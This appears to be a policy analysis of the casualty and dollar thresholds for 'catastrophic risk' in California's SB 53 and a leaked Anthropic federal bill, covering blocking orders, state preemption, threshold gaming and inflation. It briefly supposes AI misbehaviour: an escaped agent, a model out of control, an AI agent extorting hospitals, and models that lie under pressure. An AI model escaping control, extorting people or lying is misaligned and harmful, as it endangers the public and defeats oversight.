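The word "imminent" is a particular problem for unreleased models. A blocking order is most useful before release, especially for a model whose weights anyone will be able to download, because no court can recall the copies afterwards. But an attack is also furthest away at that point, so a developer could argue that "imminent" describes the attack, not the risk. The FRONTIER Act has the same ambiguity.

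One option in Anthropic's June framework would let an agency seek to restrict a model if an assessment found that it posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards. Imminence was only a reason to move faster, by fast-tracking the lawsuit or imposing a provisional measure that would lapse unless a court upheld it. The draft bill made imminence a condition for blocking a model. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, which is true of its general outline but not of the imminence requirement.

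Critics also objected to how the judge would decide. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, who explained the SB 1047 amendments in 2024 and is now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. The draft tells the judge to consider the harm of granting an order but not the harm of refusing one. Federal judges ordinarily weigh both before granting an injunction, so a judge might still consider both, but the developer's lawyers would argue that Congress left out the harm of refusing on purpose.

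Mowshowitz wants to reverse the order, so that the government takes a dangerous model down first and the parties argue about it afterwards. He says officials have in practice already done this once, to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, in an ad hoc way that damaged relations with American allies. He would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

Cimino compared the draft with how the government handles urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but he accepted that too strict a standard could keep the government from using it in a real emergency.

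His own comparison supports the critics more than he suggested. Like Anthropic's draft, Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the government to go to a federal court and show imminent danger. But a danger of death or serious physical harm to one worker is enough, and the judge can issue a temporary order of up to five days without notifying the employer. The equivalent power in the Toxic Substances Control Act covers an imminent and unreasonable risk of "serious or widespread injury" to health or the environment. That Act requires the court to disregard costs, whereas Anthropic's draft requires the court to consider them. Neither statute sets a minimum number of casualties.

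Mowshowitz rejects the comparison for another reason. He thinks weighing harms against benefits makes sense for ordinary dangers such as workplace and chemical hazards, but a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo.

### Other agencies and the states

The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. No other agency could step in if the Commerce Department hesitated because it was short of staff or the developer had allies in the administration. The bar's scope is disputed. Cimino said the draft doesn't replace the government's national security powers or its export controls, and Tech Times UK cautions against concluding that officials would have no other legal route.

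A reasonable argument for having a single route is that an administration that can halt a model through any agency can also punish a company it dislikes, and a judge is a safeguard against that. Hashim thinks this risk explains the draft, which he says came from a company that "a capricious executive branch" had already targeted. But he and Mowshowitz both conclude that Anthropic put protecting itself ahead of safety. A bill could prevent abuse by requiring a court's approval without also requiring more than 50 casualties.

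The sharpest criticism concerned state law. The draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", argued that it would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, also criticized the draft.

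The objection about the states is stronger because the draft's rules would also be hard to update. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". With the states excluded too, only Congress could fix the problem. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, said that a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal regime that can evolve.

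These objections call for different amendments:

| What critics objected to | Would lower figures fix it? | What would |
|---|---|---|
| A danger to 40 people is too small to block | Yes | Lower figures, or a definition in words |
| The danger must be imminent | No | Require a significant risk, as the June framework did |
| The judge hears the case before anything stops | No | A short provisional order with quick review |
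| Only the Commerce Department may act | No | Let another agency petition the court |
| States lose their laws and their power to suspend a model | No | Narrower preemption |
| Evaluators certify themselves | No | Licensing and federal standards |

Hashim credited the draft with better rules on companies' security than the FRONTIER Act's, and with ways of handling escaped models and AI that automates AI research. He still judged it the much weaker bill.

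### Anthropic's promise to revise

By October 20, *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive. Cimino had already said that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He said Anthropic wanted to make it clearer that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He promised only further discussion of blocking orders and the severity threshold.

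Amodei renewed his appeal to Congress in a letter. On December 1, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside the company. On December 7, Amodei gave his own account of the draft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that his team had gone further than intended by writing a complete document, which he had not read. He conceded that the wording on state law was too broad but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

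Anthropic has admitted a mistake about the states and said it is open to changing the figures, but it has not proposed new ones and does not seem to have published a revised text.

### Is harm on this scale a catastrophe?

People who work on extreme risks usually use "catastrophe" to mean something far larger than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. In the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote that a disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would not qualify as a global catastrophe, but one that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would.

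AI companies' own frameworks have mostly used figures between California's and theirs. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

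Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, has no such figures. A footnote says that "catastrophic risk" there refers generally to the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that the company addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. For novel biological and chemical weapons, the policy uses Covid-19 as its benchmark. Governments have reported about seven million deaths from the disease, roughly 140,000 times California's figure of fifty.

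So Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses. When the company writes under its own policy that catastrophic risk is low, it is not ruling out that a model could help someone kill 60 people.

| Definition | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property damage | $20 million |
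| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | $100 million, if the lowest plausible figures are 2,000 people and $200 billion |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, clearly a global catastrophe | 10 million killed | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| Anthropic's current policy | No number | No number | – |

Other fields use "catastrophic" for much smaller harms. American insurers generally call an event a catastrophe once insured losses reach $25 million, a fortieth of California's dollar threshold. Aviation regulators call a mechanical failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft. The British government, however, reserves the word for events that kill more than 1,000 people.

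Familiar accidents help show the scale of these thresholds. The collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people and would have met the casualty threshold. The collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024 killed only six, but replacing the bridge will cost several billion dollars, which is above the dollar threshold. Both were national news for weeks, and most people would call them disasters, but neither threatened the country, let alone the world. Crashes on American roads kill more than 50 people about every 12 hours, but almost never that many in one crash, so the single-incident rule would exclude those deaths.

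### Twenty million dollars per casualty

A billion dollars divided by 50 people is $20 million per person. That rate can be compared with the value of a statistical life, which federal agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This value is based on what people pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, and other agencies use somewhat different values.

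At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to $685 million, and a billion dollars to 73 deaths. The dollar threshold is therefore about 46% higher than the casualty threshold if every casualty dies.

The gap is much wider for injuries, because SB 53 and the draft count a serious injury the same as a death. The Department of Transportation values an injury that medical coders grade as "serious", the third of six levels, at only 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million. Fifty-one such injuries come to $73 million, the equivalent of about five deaths.

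TechSpot's joke has a serious point when harm is measured with these values. An attack that killed 49 people and destroyed $999 million of property would do about $1.67 billion of harm (49 × $13.7 million, plus $999 million) and meet neither threshold. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and damaged no property would meet the casualty threshold, although it would do $73 million of harm, about one twenty-third as much.

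California's legislature gave no reasons for departing from the official values, though a legislature could have good ones. Owners can insure and replace property, so it may be right to set the property damage threshold higher than an economist would. Counting injuries the same as deaths also spares developers from having to forecast who would survive.

### Whether the line should move

The argument that 50 is too high is strongest when the threshold determines whether the government can stop something. Regulators halt other dangerous products after far less harm. In January 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft the day after a panel blew out of one in flight, although nobody had died. It would be strange if officials could ground those aircraft but had to leave an escaped AI agent running because it threatened only 40 people.

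Congress could lower the death threshold in Anthropic's draft a long way without exposing every chatbot to a blocking order, because the draft also requires the harm to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model out of control. That list already excludes ordinary accidents. The usual argument against a low threshold is that a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users will play some part in a few deaths whatever its developer does, so officials could block any company they chose. This is a good argument against a low threshold on its own, but it is weaker when the harm must also have one of the listed causes.

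The argument that 50 deaths is too low is mostly an objection to calling that much harm "catastrophic." If a statute uses the word for harm on the scale of a bad train crash, no stronger term is left for a pandemic, and a company that reports a "catastrophic risk" may alarm people more than the facts justify. Opponents of regulation can also cite the definition as evidence that safety advocates exaggerate ordinary dangers. A defender of the definition could answer that statutes often give words special meanings. The low threshold may also give earlier warning of larger attacks. A developer who finds that a model could help with an attack on 60 people usually can't rule out one on 6,000, so an assessment that began at thousands of deaths would start too late.

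Both arguments can be right, because one is about when the government should act and the other is about what to call the harm. Changing the term to "severe risk" would meet the second complaint without changing anyone's duties. Whether the government should act depends on what an order would cost and how likely the harm is. Suppose pausing a widely used model for a month would cost its users $300 million. At the official value of a life, a 5% chance of 40 deaths, or two expected deaths, amounts to about $27 million, which doesn't justify the pause. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, or 100 expected deaths, amounts to about $1.4 billion, which does. If the model were a little-used test version and a pause cost $5 million, the 5% chance of 40 deaths would justify it.

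No single casualty figure gives the right answer in all three situations. A bill could set a different threshold for each power. A developer would report any escape, even a harmless one, and would assess risks of 50 or more casualties, as it does now. A judge could pause a model for a few days to prevent a handful of deaths, but would need evidence of a much larger or irreversible danger to keep it off the market for months. Such a bill would be harder to draft, and developers would have more boundaries to dispute, as companies do under China's four accident grades. But Congress would have to decide how much danger justifies each power, a decision the drafters avoided by copying California's figures.

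## How a fixed threshold shapes behaviour and changes with time

Companies will respond to the thresholds wherever legislators set them, and inflation will slowly lower the real value of the dollar figure. How strongly companies respond depends on the consequences of crossing a threshold. They have little reason to cheat if crossing it only adds a page to a report, but much more if it can take a product off the market.

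### Forty-nine casualties or fifty-one

Suppose a large developer finds that its model could help a group release a biological toxin in a theater. The table shows what follows if the developer is certain there would be 49 deaths and serious injuries, and what follows if it is certain there would be 51.

| | 49 | 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company assess the danger under its SB 53 framework? | No | Yes |
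| Must it summarize the assessment in its transparency report? | No | Yes |
| Does the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk cover this danger? | No | Yes |
| Does SB 53 protect a safety employee who reports the danger? | Only if she reasonably suspects a breach of the act | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial |
| Must the company report the attack if it happens as predicted? | No | Yes, within 15 days |
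| May it release the model? | Yes | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it |
| Could a court block the model under Anthropic's draft bill? | No | Yes, if the danger is imminent |

Most of these differences cost a company some staff time and perhaps some embarrassment. Only the last could cost it a product.

Forecasts are never exact, which makes the jump even more gradual. Suppose forecasters are 90% sure that an attack's toll would fall between about a fifth of their middle estimate and five times it. If the possible tolls follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can vary by large factors, the chance of more than 50 casualties is as follows.

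| Middle estimate | Chance of more than 50 casualties if the attack happens |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 49 | 49% |
| 51 | 51% |
| 100 | 76% |

Moving the middle estimate from 49 to 51 raises the risk from 49% to 51%. A developer who would call the risk material at 51% can hardly call it immaterial at 49%, so the developer has the same duties under both forecasts.

The company still has to decide which chances are too small to be material, and that decision creates a cutoff. A company that ignored chances below 5% would in effect start its assessments once its middle estimate reached about 10 casualties. One that ignored chances below 50% would start at 50.

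A developer estimates future harm as a range, but a court deciding liability counts victims after the event. Under Illinois's SB 3444, one more death could therefore have ended every family's negligence claim by bringing the toll to the threshold. A judge deciding whether to block a model also has to rely on a range of estimates, but must reach a yes-or-no decision.

The causal test can also sharpen the jump at the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes New York's 2025 test, which has a "probable consequence" requirement, as a narrower liability standard, and SB 53's test as a broader standard for when a risk triggers compliance.

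### Behavior near other thresholds

The closest parallel is China's use of ceilings on accidental deaths. From 2004, each province had yearly ceilings, and officials who exceeded them hurt their chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that far more reported totals fell just under the ceiling than just over it, which suggests that officials manipulated the counts.

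French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found many firms just below that size and few just above it. They estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. But some of those firms may have had more employees than they reported. Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and colleagues (2022), in *Do French Companies Under-Report Their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?*, compared firms' declared headcounts with payroll records and found much less clustering just below 50 in the payroll records.

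Disclosure rules can produce similar effects. American factories have to report releases of a toxic chemical only if they make or use more than a set quantity of it. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that up to 40% of the apparent fall in toxic releases in Massachusetts could be due to factories that fell below this threshold and stopped reporting, even though they still released some pollution.

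These results apply only partly to AI. A French firm that wants to stay at 49 employees has to turn down work or lie about a number that someone can check. An AI developer can more easily choose a slightly lower estimate, but it also gains less from this under a disclosure law. Nobody seems to have looked for such a pattern among AI developers, and at present nobody could, because SB 53 doesn't require them to publish a casualty forecast.

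### The developer makes the estimate

*Trust but Verify* explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and relies on government to verify what they disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the act provides no systematic way to verify these disclosures. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

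Small changes in an assumption can decide whether a projected toll crosses the threshold. If a toxin would reach 400 people and seriously harm 15% of them, the toll is 60. At 12%, it is 48. Honest toxicologists could easily differ by that much, so a company could choose 12% without lying. Outsiders might never see the assumption, because the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety. Companies must still describe the redactions where they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

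The developer also decides where one scenario ends and the next begins. It could describe an AI agent's extortion of 30 hospitals as one campaign that endangers 90 patients, or as 30 attacks that each endanger three. Under the single-incident rule, only the first description would meet the casualty threshold.

Companies also have reasons not to underestimate harm. If an attack hurt 60 people and the company had predicted 48, the estimate would look bad to a jury, especially if emails showed that someone had asked for a lower number. A knowingly false statement could also bring a civil penalty. But a document that calls a danger catastrophic gives future plaintiffs evidence that the company foresaw it. Which incentive is stronger probably varies by company.

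A statutory list can also draw effort away from the harms it omits. Some American air monitors take readings only one day in six. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air was significantly dirtier on the other days. The equivalent for AI would be a company that tests thoroughly whether its model will help with nerve agents but barely checks for fatal medical advice, which SB 53 leaves out.

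### How companies have used the definition

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies. The documents of five large ones treat SB 53's definition in quite different ways.

In December 2025, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quoted the definition in a footnote and said the framework's scope was "not limited to" it. Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) replaced that document. The new version gives no casualty or dollar figure, takes its terms from the European Union's Code of Practice, and adds the risk of harmful manipulation.

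OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's framework under both SB 53 and the EU Code. It keeps the California figures but refers to "greater than 50 fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries. Read alone, that wording would exclude an attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 40, which the statute covers. This is probably loose drafting, since the document gives the figures only as an example of severe harm. In any case, a company cannot narrow a statute by paraphrasing it. OpenAI adds that its older Preparedness Framework, which set its threshold at thousands of casualties, may define catastrophic risk differently.

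Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes some outcomes as "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", without giving numbers. It is broader than SB 53 in covering scams that use AI to reach many victims, whose losses the single-incident rule would count separately. But Meta also requires an outcome to be "net new", meaning that nobody could achieve it as described without general-purpose AI. The outcome must also be either immediate or impossible to repair. Meta says that other company processes deal with harms that unfold gradually. SB 53 has neither condition, though the "net new" condition resembles the test that California's legislature removed from SB 1047 in June 2024.

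| Document | Severity figures | Wider than SB 53 | Narrower than SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, December 2025 | Quotes the statute | Scope not limited to the statute | – |
| xAI, June 2026 | None | Manipulation; cyberattacks that people direct | – |
| OpenAI | More than 50 fatalities or $1 billion | Manipulation; cyberattacks that people direct | Omits serious injuries from the figure |
| Meta, version 2 | None | Mass scams; cyberattacks that people direct | Harm must be new, and either immediate or irreparable; focuses on chemical and biological weapons, not radiological or nuclear ones |
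| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | None | Manipulation; cyberattacks that people direct | – |

The last row refers to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google has no separate compliance document, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other laws alongside its voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyber offense, all four kinds of weapon, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

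The companies have mostly gone beyond California's list of conduct, and European law explains much of this. The EU Code names manipulation as a risk that every signatory must assess. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but returned to the subject in the document it wrote for regulators. This supports the worry that companies study what the law names. But naming a risk may not lead to much testing. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory, has set no detailed tiers for it, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

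Companies seem to make little use of the exact figures in their daily work. Instead, they test what a model can do and assign it to a tier. OpenAI's second tier for weapons begins when a model meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, whether the likely toll is 40 or 4,000. Meta rates models "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower" in its preparedness reports. A company that wanted to avoid a duty would therefore gain more by adjusting a capability test than by cutting a casualty forecast from 51 to 49.

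Some companies apply their capability thresholds with a margin for error, which each company chooses for itself. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels so that a model doesn't reach those levels between assessments.

A company's tests can be only loosely related to the statutory harm, as in xAI's December 2025 document. A model was acceptable if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Just under that rate, someone who asked 20 such questions would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer, if the results were independent (1 − 0.95^20). The document doesn't explain how that rate relates to a risk of 50 casualties. It set a looser limit for dishonesty, accepting a model that lied in fewer than half of its answers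 on a test of lying under pressure.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

### A billion dollars in 2035 and 2045

SB 53's dollar threshold isn't indexed, so its real value falls each year by the rate of inflation:

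real value = $1 billion ÷ (1 + inflation rate)^years

| Inflation | Year | Value of the threshold in 2025 dollars | Figure that would keep pace with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2035 | $820 million | $1.22 billion |
| 2% | 2045 | $673 million | $1.49 billion |
| 3% | 2035 | $744 million | $1.34 billion |
| 3% | 2045 | $554 million | $1.81 billion |

A cyberattack that destroyed $600 million of property in 2025 would fall well short of a $1 billion threshold. After 20 years of 3% annual inflation, the same damage would cost $1.08 billion and meet the threshold, which would then be worth only $554 million in 2025 dollars. If cyber losses keep the distribution that Henderson and colleagues found, a threshold of $554 million would cover roughly 50% to 65% more attacks than one of $1 billion.

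Inflation lowers the real value of the dollar threshold but doesn't affect the casualty threshold, so the exchange rate between them changes. It starts at $20 million per casualty and would fall to about $11 million in real terms by 2045 at 3% inflation. It would pass the official value of a life, $13.7 million, in about 2038 at 3% inflation or 2044 at 2%. Inflation would bring the rate closer to the official value until then, and push it further below that value afterwards.

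Whether the drift does harm depends on the law. Under a disclosure law, companies would have to study somewhat smaller disasters, which is little cause for concern. Under a law that let courts block models, the drift would widen the government's power without a vote. Under a liability shield like SB 3444, it would protect developers after smaller and smaller losses.

### What officials may update

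California's yearly review of SB 53 doesn't include the severity figures. The Department of Technology must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this, and it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to that month's California State Assembly committee analysis. The legislature replaced this power with yearly recommendations, according to the committee's September analysis.

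It makes sense to review the computing threshold more often than the casualty threshold, because better training methods let companies build dangerous models with fewer operations. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the computing threshold, although American government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests that a coverage threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. The harm of 51 deaths doesn't change as training methods improve. The dollar threshold can't be left alone for the same reason, because the value of a dollar changes every year.

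The FRONTIER Act has the same omission. The U.S. House text requires a Commerce Department official to review the coverage thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion. The official may raise the thresholds but not lower them. The thresholds should cover the companies whose activities present catastrophic risk, so the official would adjust them to fit a severity definition that only Congress could change. Among the enacted state laws, only New York's provides for a review that can include the casualty and dollar figures.

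### Remedies

Indexing the threshold to inflation is the easiest fix, because Congress or a state legislature could add it in a sentence. SB 1047 would have rounded its adjusted threshold to the nearest $100, which is far too precise for losses that experts often can't estimate within a factor of two. Adjusting the figure every five years and rounding to the nearest $100 million would be enough. At 2% inflation, the first adjustment would raise a $1 billion threshold to $1.1 billion. But indexing would preserve an unexplained figure indefinitely.

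A scheduled review could reconsider the dollar figure, the casualty count and the meaning of "serious injury". It would need evidence, but the state's yearly incident summaries may never include an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. A review with power to change the figures would also attract lobbying. If the review could only recommend changes for the legislature to vote on, the process would be slower but harder for one company to capture.

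Tiers would replace a single large jump in requirements with several smaller ones. Google DeepMind already uses two tiers, for "significant" and "severe" risks, and requires a fuller written safety argument only for the second. SB 53 lets companies use several tiers for capabilities, but its own definition of severity has only one tier. The Chinese death ceilings suggest that people will manipulate numbers near any boundary that affects their careers, but smaller steps would give them less to gain by doing so.

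The most thorough change would be to weigh severity together with probability. A law could, for example, impose duties once expected casualties reach 0.5 a year. A yearly chance of 1% of 50 casualties, 10% of 5, or 1 in 10,000 of 5,000 would each meet that threshold. In their documents, OpenAI and xAI use two identical sentences to say that they consider the scale and probability of harm before accepting a risk. SB 53's findings also refer to due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", although none of the law's duties increases with the amount of harm.

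This approach fits the danger better than a fixed threshold, but it depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Murray and colleagues' highest estimate of yearly ransomware losses was about 200 times their lowest. A developer could also understate both the probability and the size of the harm, rather than the size alone. And an expected toll can give the same weight to a likely small accident and a remote catastrophe, which many people would want a law to treat differently. The approach is better suited to deciding how much care a known danger requires than to deciding whether a company has any duty.

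A more modest rule might work better for the duty to assess. It could require developers to give the state their range of likely casualties for each scenario, the chance of exceeding 50, and their reasons for treating linked attacks as one incident or several. The state could keep the details confidential. If forecasts from many companies clustered at 45 to 50, officials would have a reason to ask for the calculations behind them.
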